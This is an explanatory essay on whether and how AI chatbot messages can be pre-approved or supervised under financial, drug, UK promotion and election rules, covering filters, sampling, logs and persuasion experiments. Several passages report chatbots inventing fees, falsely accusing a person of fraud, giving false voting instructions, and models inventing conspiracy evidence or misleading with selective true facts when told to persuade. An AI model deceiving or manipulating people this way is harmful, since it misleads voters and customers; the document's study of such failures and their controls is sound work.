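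Usage policies might still influence a lawsuit as evidence of what a careful sponsor does. Walters had no such evidence. A rule requiring a qualified person to review every recommendation about medicine would help the pharmacy's customer show that the pharmacy had skipped an ordinary precaution. The policies would be less useful to the bookkeeper whom a campaign's bot falsely accused. Anthropic's ban on false information about candidates doesn't describe any precaution, and the campaign could answer that OpenAI's ban on campaign bots reflects caution about politics and doesn't set a standard for running such a bot carefully.

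## Approving content in advance when there is no fixed text

Under *pre-approval*, a responsible person has to clear a message before the public sees it. Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review a dose recommendation before a customer receives it is a private form of this. Governments and regulators have long required pre-approval, or something close to it, for advertisements for investments, medicines and candidates. A manager or an official can read an advertisement first because it is finished before the public sees it, but the Senate campaign's bot writes its replies only after a voter asks something. Whether a pre-approval rule can work for such a bot depends on whether the rule applies to the bot as a whole, each conversation or each reply.

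### Twenty-five investors in thirty days

American stockbroking firms answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* sorts a firm's written messages mainly by how many people receive them. A message to more than 25 retail investors (roughly, anyone other than an institution) within 30 days is a "retail communication", and a qualified manager, called a principal, must approve it before the firm uses it. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence". The firm must supervise it through written procedures, staff training and follow-up checks, but nobody has to read each item before it goes out.

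Suppose 200 customers ask a broker's bot in one month whether a particular fund suits somebody near retirement, and the bot words each answer differently. If each reply is a separate communication, the firm has sent 200 pieces of correspondence, and no principal needs to see any of them. If the bot had instead given everyone the same answer written by a person, a principal would have had to approve it, so this reading makes the rule stricter for the text that is easier to check. If the bot as a whole is the communication, the firm has made it available to everyone who visits the website, so a principal must approve it first, but the rule doesn't specify what the principal would read.

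A principal need not approve a retail communication in advance if the firm posts it on an interactive online forum, or if the communication neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products. A bot's explanation of how pension accounts work probably qualifies for the second exception, but if the customer then asks which account to open, the bot's answer may not.

In May 2024 FINRA told firms that chatbot messages may fall into any of its categories of communication, depending on their nature and on how many people receive them. It did not explain whether to count the people who receive a particular reply or everyone who uses the bot, and it still has not settled the question. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people check the outputs regularly. For the rules on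 chatbot messages, it only refers readers to the 2024 answer.

In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the general requirement. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) describes pre-use approval as hard to apply to AI-generated messages, partly because a message's category depends on its distribution and content, and partly because firms can produce so many messages so fast. Each firm would instead decide in written procedures which kinds of message a principal must approve in advance, based on factors such as how complex the product is, whether the message recommends anything or seems tailored to one person, and how qualified its preparer is. A model has no qualifications, so FINRA suggests that firms consider the experience of the people who supervise or validate the tool. Firms would still be barred from making false or misleading statements and would remain fully responsible for what they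 send.

The July proposal was open for comment until 11 September. In the autumn, the SEC approved a different change to Rule 2210 (Almazora, 2026, *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*). That change lets brokers show customers targeted returns and doesn't remove pre-approval. Sarthak Gupta, a data scientist who supports the July proposal, wrote in a personal comment letter that when a model drafts ten thousand messages, "reviewing any one of them is theater" (*Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*).

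### Copies for the drug regulator

Drug companies must normally submit promotional material for a prescription drug to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they first distribute or publish it, according to the FDA's *Advertising & Promotional Labeling Questions and Answers*. Federal law forbids the FDA to require prior approval of a prescription drug advertisement's content, except in extraordinary circumstances.

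The FDA has stricter rules for some products that it approves early, on preliminary evidence. According to eCFR's *§ 601.45 Promotional materials*, the maker of such a biological product (a vaccine or an antibody, for example) must submit its launch advertising while the FDA is still reviewing the product. From 120 days after approval, the maker must submit new material at least 30 days before using it. Unless the FDA agreed to some other arrangement, the maker could not meet this requirement with a bot that improvised answers about the product, because the answers would not exist 30 days in advance.

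The FDA came closest to dealing with conversation in its 2014 draft *Fulfilling Regulatory Requirements for Postmarketing Submissions of Interactive Promotional Media*, which covers blogs, social networks and other media where people communicate in real time. The draft recommends that a company submit the whole site once, with notes marking the interactive parts. After that, a monthly list of sites is enough, without copies of what people wrote, if the sites are open to anyone. If access is restricted, the company should send the conversations themselves every month, because the FDA may be unable to see them.

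A chat window on a drug's public website is on an open site, which suggests that the company should include it in the monthly list. But only the patient and the company can see each chat, so the reason for requesting copies from restricted sites applies fully here too. A cautious company would submit its logs. The draft also makes a company responsible for promotional content over which it has even limited influence, which leaves it little room to avoid responsibility by arguing that the model chose the words.

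The FDA still listed the document as a draft in April 2026. Eglovitch (2026), in *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion*, quotes Jason Cober, who spent 17 years at the agency, as saying that no FDA guideline covers AI in drug promotion and that companies "have to make inferences".

A recent FDA letter suggests what the agency might object to in a bot's answers. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) describes the agency's complaint about a web page for the drug Lucemyra, which displayed the benefits prominently but hid the safety information under a heading that readers had to click open. The company had also failed to submit the page when it first published it. A bot that explains a drug's benefits but mentions side effects only if the patient asks would have much the same fault. Approving each sentence in advance would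 not reveal this fault, since every sentence could be true.

Virginia Foley, another speaker whom Eglovitch reports, described a method that keeps approval possible. Her company writes small self-contained units of text and assembles them into emails, posts and television advertisements. A bot restricted to choosing among approved units would produce little text of its own, though somebody would still have to check the combinations, because two accurate units can be misleading side by side. The method extends a practice regulators already accept. FINRA doesn't require a firm to refile a fund's fact sheet if only the figures have changed since it filed the template. This kind of approval doesn't cover a language model that writes its own sentences instead of filling in a template.

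### The British rule against approving a conversation

In the UK, a business that the financial regulator has not authorised generally commits a crime if it invites people to invest, unless an authorised firm has approved the content of the invitation or an exemption applies. *COBS 4.10 Approving and confirming compliance of financial promotions*, part of the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, requires the authorised firm to confirm that the invitation complies with the rules and then keep checking that it does.

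These rules already cover promotions with no fixed text, although they were written with salespeople in mind. The FCA's *CONC 3.11 Not approving certain financial promotions* (2014), which covers consumer credit, forbids a firm to approve a promotion that somebody will make during a personal visit, a telephone call or "other interactive dialogue". An authorised firm may still have such conversations itself, because it answers to the regulator for what it tells people.

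It is harder to say whether a chatbot has an interactive dialogue in this sense. *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Financial Promotion) Order 2005* (2005) uses the same words to define a "real time communication". The FCA's *PERG 8.10 Types of financial promotion* explains that a dialogue by letter, by email or in a publication counts as non-real time even if it is interactive, and that publications include websites. A chat window on a web page therefore seems to be non-real time, however quickly it replies.

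Text messages aren't on that list, so a court would have to consider the features that the Order treats as signs of a non-real time communication. One is that the recipient gets a record to keep, which a text thread provides. Another is that many people receive identical words, which isn't true of generated replies. A third is that the system doesn't normally enable or require an immediate response, but a texting bot invites one. On balance, texting with a bot looks more like a real time communication, such as a sales call, than a non-real time one, such as a newsletter.

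An unauthorised lender that wants a bot to promote its loans can't get the bot's unscripted messages approved in advance under either classification. If the bot works by text and counts as an interactive dialogue, no authorised firm may approve its messages. If it works through a website, an authorised firm may approve its messages only after confirming that they comply, which the firm can't do for messages that don't exist yet. The lender can either get its own authorisation or use fixed text.

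### Transcripts in India, a candidate's voice in America

Since a Supreme Court order in 2004, parties and candidates in India have had to obtain a certificate from an election committee before showing a political advertisement on television. The Election Commission later extended the requirement to other media, including social media and bulk text messages. A recognised party or a candidate must apply at least three days before the broadcast, and other advertisers at least seven. The application includes two copies of the advertisement and an attested transcript.

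If the Senate campaign were in India, it would need a certificate for the opening text that its staff sent to a million people. It is less clear whether the replies would need one, since each goes to one voter and is not obviously "bulk". If the committee treated them as part of the same operation, the campaign could not apply for a certificate, because it can't attest a transcript of a conversation that hasn't happened. The Commission's instructions also exempt what a party posts on its own accounts, and a party could argue that a bot on its own website should be exempt too.

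Under American federal law, candidates approve their own advertisements, and no official checks them. Since 2002, a candidate's television and radio advertisements have had to include the candidate's own statement that he or she approved them. Television advertisements must also show the candidate's picture and a written line that lasts at least four seconds. The statement is meant to make candidates hesitate before running an attack that they must personally endorse.

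The rule doesn't apply to text messages, so the Senate campaign's bot doesn't need a statement of approval. A candidate who added one anyway would be claiming too much, because nobody can approve 100,000 replies that a model hasn't written yet. An outside group's broadcast must instead include a statement that the group "is responsible for the content of this advertising". A sponsor could truthfully attach that sentence to a bot, because people can accept responsibility for words they haven't read.

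The table shows how an improvised reply fits each regime.

| Regime | What has to happen | How a bot's reply fits |
|---|---|---|
| US brokers (current rule) | A principal approves text before more than 25 retail investors get it | No approval needed if each reply counts separately; approval needed if the bot counts as one communication |
| US prescription drugs | The company files copies at first use | The site is filed once; the chats may have to follow every month |
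| UK promotions by unauthorised firms | An authorised firm confirms compliance, then approves | On a website, approvable only in theory; by text, probably not approvable |
| Indian election advertising | A committee certifies the advertisement and its transcript | The opening bulk text needs a certificate; the replies are unclear |
| US candidates' broadcast advertising | The candidate states his or her approval | Not covered |

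A sponsor can't tell from any of these rules what it has to do with a bot. The broker's obligations depend on the method of counting, and the British lender's depend on whether it chooses a website or a phone number, even though the model and the listener's risk may be the same in each case.

### The cost of reading every reply

Someone could simply read every reply before it goes out. Lin thinks that no human campaign staff could vet such a volume of real-time content. This is too pessimistic for a campaign the size of Wisconsin's, which had about 10,000 conversations in just under three weeks. Assume that the bot sends ten messages in each conversation and that a reviewer takes 30 seconds over each message:

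$$10{,}000 \times 10 \times 30 \text{ seconds} = 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 833 \text{ hours}$$

A reviewer working 40 hours a week would put in 120 hours over three weeks, so seven reviewers could do the job. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, they would cost about $21,000, or roughly $2 per conversation. A committee that can afford to text a million people can probably afford that. Lin's point holds for larger operations, since reviewing a million conversations in the same period would take nearly 700 reviewers and cost more than $2 million.

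The harder problem is delay. Convos advertises replies within 30 seconds, and a reviewer would need all of that time just to read one. Messages arrive unevenly because campaigns send their opening texts in large batches. The 100,000 replies average about 4,800 a day. If half of a day's replies fall due in the hour after a batch goes out, reviewers would have 2,400 to check, or 20 hours of reading. Seven reviewers can check 840 an hour, so a voter who writes at the end of that hour would wait nearly two hours for an answer. To keep up, the campaign would need 20 reviewers for that hour and far fewer for the rest of the day.

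Whether a delay matters depends on the channel. Someone in a shop's chat window will leave after a few minutes, but people who text are used to waiting, and a volunteer answering by hand would also take a while. A voter who gets a correct answer about her polling place after an hour has lost very little, unless it is election day. The campaign would lose more, because some voters would have put their phones away, and a vendor whose main selling point is speed would lose the most.

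Thirty seconds per message may also be too short. Any trained reviewer would stop the text-voting claim at a glance. The refund claim is harder to catch because the bot took the 60 days from a real page, and a reviewer who half remembers that page might think the number is right. Checking the claim that a court convicted the opponent of fraud would require a search of court records. If one message in ten needs another five minutes of checking, the total doubles to about 1,670 hours, and the campaign needs 14 reviewers.

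FINRA's figures suggest that even qualified people miss a good deal in fixed text. A principal has to approve every communication before the firm files it with FINRA. Between 2023 and 2025, firms filed 172,898 communications after first use, and FINRA's staff found 10% of them noncompliant. For filings from firms in their first year of membership, which must file before use, the share was 69%. A communication can be noncompliant without being false, since a missing disclosure is enough. The filings are also not a random sample, because the filing rules single out new firms and certain products, such as mutual funds. Still, the principals were approving finished documents, with no voter waiting for a reply. A reviewer who has passed 400 correct messages in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully than the principals read those documents.

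FINRA's reviewers took an average of 17 business days in 2025 to review material that firms filed before use, down from 40 in 2023. If an outside regulator reviewed the bot's answers at the 2025 speed, a voter who asked a question three weeks before an election would get the answer around polling day.

### When a state demands approval

If a state required its election office to clear every AI-written message to a voter, American courts would almost certainly strike the law down as a *prior restraint*. A prior restraint is an official rule or order that stops speech before it happens instead of penalising it afterwards. The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A judge had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper under a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" publications, and the Supreme Court reversed him by five votes to four. The officials the paper had attacked could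 sue for libel, but the state could not silence the paper in advance. The Court has since said that any prior restraint carries a heavy presumption against its validity.

Courts can strike down even a mild permit requirement. An Ohio village required people to register with the mayor for a free, routinely issued permit before going door to door. In 2002 the Supreme Court held the rule invalid for religious and political canvassers, because people in a free society should not have to notify the government before speaking to their neighbours. A campaign's texting bot does much the same work as a canvasser. A state could object that the Ohio canvassers were human, but so are the people in the campaign behind the bot, and voters have an interest in hearing from that campaign.

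The Court has tolerated some advance licensing of films, provided that the censor decides quickly and must then go to court to justify a ban. In a text conversation, the censor would have to decide within seconds. Asking the campaign to submit only its system prompt would solve the problem of volume, but an official would still be deciding which arguments a candidate may make, which is the constitutional problem. Lin's proposal for Canada avoids this because sponsors would not have to wait for permission. They would instead give the authorities, on request, a written description of the bot's instructions, listing what it may promote, which claims are off limits and when it must hand over to a person.

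Advertising by brokers and drug companies gets less protection than political speech. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked in 1980 that commercial speech is sturdy enough that the usual doctrine on prior restraints may not apply to it. So a state might lawfully require a pharmacy to have its bot's dosage advice checked in advance, but not a campaign to have its criticism of an opponent checked. India's constitution expressly permits "reasonable restrictions" on speech, and its Supreme Court itself set up the certification of political advertisements.

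A state could instead require the campaign's own staff to approve each message. This would not be a classic prior restraint, because no official could refuse anything. The state would compare its law with the candidate's approval statement, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2003. But that statement takes a few seconds of airtime and delays nothing, while compulsory review would in practice forbid instant replies by machine. The campaign would cite *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), in which the Court struck down Colorado's ban on paying people to collect signatures for ballot proposals, partly because the ban reduced the number of people who could carry the message and so the size of the audience they could reach. Compulsory review similarly limits conversations, and a court would probably ask why a notice would not be enough. The state would need evidence of harm that notices don't prevent, such as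 false voting instructions. A law that required review only of replies about how, when and where to vote would therefore stand a much better chance than one covering everything the bot writes.

### When the sponsor approves its own messages

These objections don't apply to a campaign that chooses to read its bot's replies before sending them, because a private sponsor that holds back a message is only deciding what to say in its own name, and the First Amendment protects that decision. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised, because choosing what to print is the editor's job. The vendor can't complain of censorship either, but its contract may not give the campaign the right to hold messages for review. If it doesn't, the campaign should ask for that right before signing.

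A public body may also review what its own chatbot tells people. A city is not censoring anyone when it reviews its own speech, so New York could have had a lawyer clear every answer MyCity gave about tips or cash payments without raising a constitutional question. For a bot that answers the same few hundred questions from business owners, the city could have avoided most of the delay of reviewing each answer by approving standard answers once.

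Reviewing replies can also help or hurt the sponsor's legal position. A reviewer who checked a reply against the right page can give an English business the reasonable belief it must prove under the Misrepresentation Act. Under the American rule on actual malice, a staffer who recognises the conviction claim as false and approves it anyway gives the opponent proof of knowledge that he would lack if nobody had read the reply.

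## Approving and supervising the system instead of the words

A campaign that can't read every reply before sending it can still control the software that writes the replies. It can let the model choose only from prewritten answers, restrict it to approved documents, check each reply automatically, test the bot before launch, read a sample of messages afterwards, or correct mistakes once somebody finds them. These controls are listed roughly from strictest to loosest, and a careful sponsor would use several at once. Strict controls make false statements less likely, but they also limit the questions the bot can answer.

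### A library of approved answers

Under the strictest arrangement, people write and approve the answers in advance, and the model only picks the one that fits the question. With this setup, the Senate campaign's bot could not call the opponent a convicted fraudster unless somebody at the campaign had written that.

A model that must pick from a fixed list can still pick an option that doesn't fit the question, so *Lost in the Fallback* (2026), a study of such models, separates allowed choices from correct ones. Suppose a voter asks whether she can text in her vote, and the bot picks the approved line "Text VOTE to find your polling place." The line is accurate, but she may take it to mean that she can.

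The list therefore needs a fallback, such as a hand-off to staff, for questions that none of the answers fit. A designer can define the fallback by naming its topics or by sending it everything outside the regular topics. The study treats the two definitions as logically equivalent, which they are when the designer knows all the topics beforehand. A campaign never does, so it would have to use the second definition.

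The measured performance of such bots varies widely. *Evaluating the Usability of an HIV Prevention Artificial Intelligence Chatbot in Malaysia* reports that the bot properly answered 92% of the questions its designers had prepared for. It failed to help in 31 conversations, including one in which the user asked to talk to a person. Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's tax chatbot, followed rules instead of generating text, but federal auditors found that it was right only about a third of the time, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). Fixed text prevents a bot from inventing sentences, but the bot can still give a customer the wrong answer.

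The drawback is that the bot feels like a telephone menu. It can't discuss a local bridge if nobody has written an answer about it, and the campaign has to approve each answer again in every language it offers. A vendor like Convos, which advertises replies in any language, would be selling a much more limited product.

### Answers tied to approved documents

With the next control, the model writes its own sentences but may use only documents the sponsor has approved, and it must decline to answer if they don't contain the answer. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) tested this on 62 questions about cancer. The website of Japan's National Cancer Center covered half of them. The researchers gave two models the centre's pages, Google search results or no sources, and experienced clinicians reviewed the answers.

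| What the model could consult | Model | Questions answered (of 62) | Answers with false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cancer centre's pages | GPT-4 | 22 | 0 |
| The cancer centre's pages | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 |
| Google results | GPT-4 | 30 | 8 |
| Google results | GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 |
| Nothing | Each model | 62 | About 24 |

Neither model answered any of the 31 questions that the centre's pages didn't cover, as the designers wanted. But GPT-4 also declined nine of the 31 questions that the pages did cover, while GPT-3.5 declined only one and made two mistakes.

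These are old models, but newer ones show a similar trade-off. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a system for research groups that restricts a model's answers to a collection of sources. In one comparison, the restriction reduced the share of attempted answers that were wrong from 51.8% to 10.4%, and the share of questions that the model attempted from 84.4% to 62.8%. Out of 1,000 questions, the unrestricted model would give 407 right answers and 437 wrong ones, while the restricted model would give 563 right answers and 65 wrong ones. The loss of usefulness is therefore smaller than the drop in answers suggests, because most of the missing answers were false. Where the collection contained the answer, the restriction reduced coverage by at most four percentage points.

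A sponsor can recover some of the lost coverage by approving more documents. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) describes a plan to let the agency's new generative chatbot draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000. More pages let the chatbot answer more questions, but they also make it more likely that several rules apply to the same question. The audit of company chatbots described earlier found that 29% of replies were wrong in that situation. Officials approved each page for people who would read all of it, and nobody approved the combinations of pages. Page approval alone would not have stopped the refund claim, which came from an accurate, approved page.

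### A second check on every reply

*Finbot* (2026) demonstrates a payments assistant with an output filter that compares each draft with the customer's records. In one scenario, two consecutive drafts include an invented fee. The filter rejects both, and the software instead builds a plain reply from the records, giving the date the customer can expect the money. The filter can also catch a draft that takes an amount from the wrong record or reverses the policy it cites. The researchers planted these errors, so the demonstration shows how the system recovers from a caught mistake but not how many naturally occurring ones the filter would miss.

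Filters also flag harmless text. *HalluDetect* (2025) checks a chatbot that answers questions about consumer law. Its first pass flagged the closing line "Feel free to ask..." as unsupported because no source document contained an offer of help. A further pass rates how serious each flagged passage is, so that only the serious ones count.

Suppose the campaign's bot sends 100,000 messages, of which 2% are false. A decent filter might stop 80% of the false ones and wrongly stop 5% of the true ones. These rates are invented.

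| | False messages | True messages |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Stopped | 1,600 | 4,900 |
| Sent | 400 | 93,100 |

Three-quarters of the stopped messages are fine, and 400 false ones still reach voters. But reading only the 6,500 stopped drafts, at 30 seconds each, would take staff about 54 hours, compared with 833 hours for reading everything. A filter is therefore much more attractive for choosing what staff should read than for replacing their reading. It is weakest at catching mistakes that the checking model shares with the writing model, such as outdated information about voting rules that both learned in training.

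Large companies put checks at more than one stage. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a commercial assistant that screens the question first, tests each step while the system works, and reviews the references and any risky phrasing at the end. If something fails, it gives a cautious reply and records the reason. The log separates technical failures, such as a timeout, from policy failures, such as a case that no rule covers, because different people have to fix them. In the campaign's case, the vendor would handle the timeouts, and someone at the campaign would have to decide the refund rule.

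### Testing before launch

A sponsor can also ask the finished bot a long list of questions, grade the answers and launch only if the score is high enough. The clinic in the Hamm case, which added its filter after a complaint, could have caught the bot's mistake before launch by asking one obvious question. Testing doesn't restrict what people can do with the bot, but the score covers only the questions the testers asked.

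According to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), the Canada Revenue Agency's internal testing at one point put its chatbot Charlie past a 70% accuracy threshold. That was about twice the rate the auditors found, but the two exercises used different questions and possibly different standards for a correct answer. The agency replaced Charlie with a generative version in November 2025 and reported that the new version had scored about 90% in tests before release. That may well be an improvement, but the 70% for Charlie also came from the agency's own testing.

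A test result is also out of date once the model changes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o argue about politics with members of the public. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 release than for the August 2024 release, although the model's name and estimated size were the same and only OpenAI's later training differed. A campaign that tested its bot on the older release and then let the vendor switch to the newer one would have had a less accurate bot than the one it had tested. The campaign should ask the vendor to keep the same version, or repeat the test after every change to the model, the prompt or the documents.

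### Reading a sample

After launch, staff can read a random sample of the messages, which gives a good estimate of the system's accuracy. The Canada Revenue Agency was too pessimistic when, according to iPhone in Canada, it acknowledged that it couldn't confirm its new chatbot's accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction.

If a share $p$ of all messages is false, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen messages contain no false one is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one for which this chance is 5%:

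$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If staff read 300 random messages and find nothing false, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In a campaign of 100,000 messages, up to 1,000 could still be false.

| Random messages read, none false | 95% upper bound on the error rate | False messages possible in 100,000 | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
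|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 25 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 | 83 hours |

The upper bound on the error rate is higher when the sample contains mistakes. If 3 of 300 messages are false, the estimated rate is 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.6%. In the best result from the Japanese cancer study, GPT-4 made no mistakes in 22 answers based on the centre's pages, but its true error rate could still be as high as 13%.

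A random sample is poor at finding rare, serious errors. Suppose that only 200 of the campaign's 100,000 replies are about how to vote. A sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none of them, so the bot could tell all 200 voters to vote by text without the reviewers noticing. Reading all 200 replies would take under two hours. The campaign should read every reply on a few dangerous subjects and sample the rest. It should also sample whole conversations, because errors compound as a conversation continues.

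A large sample doesn't help if it isn't random. The Canada Revenue Agency reported that 77% of callers to its contact centres were satisfied, but auditors found that the figure came from surveys of less than 2% of answered calls, according to Daily Hive's *Canadians calling CRA face delays, often given wrong info, auditor general finds*. The surveys left out everyone who never got through. A campaign that judges its bot by complaints makes a similar mistake, since a voter who believes a false answer has no reason to complain.

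### Logs and correction notices

The last control is a log, which is used after the damage is done. It needs to record the question, the reply, the documents the software retrieved, the filter's result, and the versions of the prompt and the model. Yao would make such "forensic logging" part of the duty of care for AI agents, along with having a person confirm important steps while the agent runs.

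With that record, if a staffer finds the text-voting claim in one conversation, they can search for it in all the others and text a correction to everyone who received it. No campaign could do this with a leaflet, because it never knew who had read it.

Corrections can work very well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then revealed the deception and used a second conversation to rebut the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

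The participants got this correction at once, in a full conversation, as part of a study. A campaign's correction would be one text, perhaps days later, and some voters would not open it. But "You can't vote by text" is much easier to grasp than a rebuttal of a conspiracy theory. The notice about voting has to arrive before the polls close, which is a reason to read those replies daily.

Sponsors may hesitate to issue a correction because it admits a mistake. American federal courts don't normally accept later repairs as proof of earlier negligence, though a message that admits an error may not count as a repair. Silence is riskier once staff have seen the error, at least if the bot is still running.

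### What the experiments on voters measured

These controls all assume that the sponsor wants accurate replies. A campaign also wants to win votes, and two large studies published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, suggest that the two aims can conflict.

Hause Lin led the *Nature* experiments, which took place around real elections. About two months before the 2024 vote, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and rated the candidates before and after. All of them knew they were talking to an AI. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, on a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the bots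 moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

A shift of a few points on a warmth scale does not necessarily change a vote. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said that about one in ten people in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a changed voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

The researchers had told the bots to stick to facts, and most of the claims were accurate. When they stopped a bot from using facts, it became far less persuasive. In all three countries, the bots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, stress that this happened despite the instruction to remain truthful. A sponsor's model can therefore be less reliable for one client than for another, even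 with the same accuracy instruction.

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested what makes a bot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, gave the models eight different strategies, and checked 466,769 claims. The most persuasive strategy, packing the conversation with facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values did worse, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

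But claims were less accurate when the models were told to use facts. With the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The researchers also trained a second model to pick, from at least a dozen drafts, the reply most likely to change the listener's mind. On open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced accuracy by 2.2 points. With the most persuasive combinations of methods, the bots made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6 claims, were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0%, or about 0.9 claims, were inaccurate.

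False claims did not explain the persuasion, since one model became no more convincing when the researchers told it to make things up. Rand explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a bot that needs a great many facts will "run out of good ones". The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests the same possible explanation in *How do AI models persuade?* and plans to investigate it further.

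In later experiments with newer models, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) found that AI moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and raised about three times as much for Save the Children. The bots made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to roughly 50 words per message and a delay of about a minute and a half, the number fell to 12, and the bots did no better than debating champions who had trained against them. A campaign could adopt those limits as a control, which would leave its reviewers a third as many claims to check and enough time to read each short message, but it would lose most of the bot's advantage over a volunteer.

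Listeners are not a safeguard against inaccurate claims, because in these experiments the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the speaker had lied (a correlation of 0.05). The AI's effect also faded, from a shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 points five to ten months after conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

### An instruction to persuade as evidence of fault

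Suppose the Senate campaign's system prompt reads "Win this voter over. Give as many facts and figures as you can." The bookkeeper whom the bot falsely accused of fraud has to prove only negligence. The bookkeeper's lawyer could show the jury the *Science* study, published in December 2025, which found that this kind of instruction can raise the share of false claims. A campaign that used such a prompt after that date without a filter or a sampling plan chose the riskier set-up and could have known it was riskier.

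The lawyer could add that a precaution would have taken little effort, since the burden $B$ in Learned Hand's formula was one sentence in a prompt. Costello and colleagues ran an experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o, then repeated it with an added instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model argued for conspiracy theories, the instruction cut the share of plainly false claims from 22.8% to 5.9% and the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. When it argued against them, it stayed about as persuasive as before. On that evidence, a campaign with a sound case loses little persuasiveness by requiring accuracy.

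The campaign can fairly answer that persuading voters is what campaigns are for, and that a court that treated the aim itself as careless would be penalising ordinary politics. Greater persuasiveness also doesn't always reduce accuracy. Among the open models that the *Science* researchers trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The damaging evidence would be narrower, such as an order to pile up facts with nobody checking them, or a vendor's system that picks whichever draft wins over the most voters.

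This would be less help to the opponent, who has to prove actual malice, because even if 29.7% of claims are false, any single claim is more likely to be true than false.

A model told to be accurate can also mislead people with true statements, and no filter prevents this. In the experiment, the model still raised belief in conspiracy theories somewhat, apparently by selecting true facts and leaving out the context. The campaign's bot could text "A court convicted the finance director of the firm he founded", which is accurate according to the folder but would lead many readers to the wrong conclusion about the opponent. A checker that reviews one claim at a time would approve it.

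The choice of model also matters. Costello and colleagues gave four leading models of early 2026 permission to invent evidence for conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. No honest campaign would give that permission, but the results show how differently models respond to a bad instruction from a sponsor.

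### Lin's instruction set

Lin proposes that Canadian sponsors keep a written description of their bot's instructions, called an "instruction set", as a record of the system they approved. It would cover the permitted messages, banned claims and hand-over rules, where the bot operates and, in general terms, which AI service it uses. Elections Canada or the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the law, could ask for the file during the regulated periods around an election. Lin's reason is that a public registry can hold a copy of an advertisement but can't usefully hold thousands of private conversations.

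For the Senate campaign, the file might let the bot promote the candidate's platform and criticise the opponent's voting record. It might ban any statement that a named person has committed a crime, and send every question about how to vote to the county election office. Each rule covers a subject where one wrong sentence does real harm.

Lin argues that a bot of this kind works more like a canvasser than an advertisement, because it talks with one voter at a time and adapts to the answers. A campaign approves a briefing, holds a practice session and sends canvassers out, but nobody approves what they say on the doorstep.

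| | Human canvasser | Campaign bot |
|---|---|---|
| What the campaign approves | A briefing and a script | The instruction set |
| How it checks beforehand | Practice conversations | Test questions |
| What record remains | Usually a note of the voter's views | Every word |
| How far one misunderstanding travels | One person's round | Potentially every conversation |

A bot is easier to check than a canvasser because a supervisor can look up exactly what it told a voter, but its mistakes can spread further. One bot can give every donor the same wrong answer in a day, while fifty canvassers who misread the refund page will misread it in different ways, and some will ask about it.

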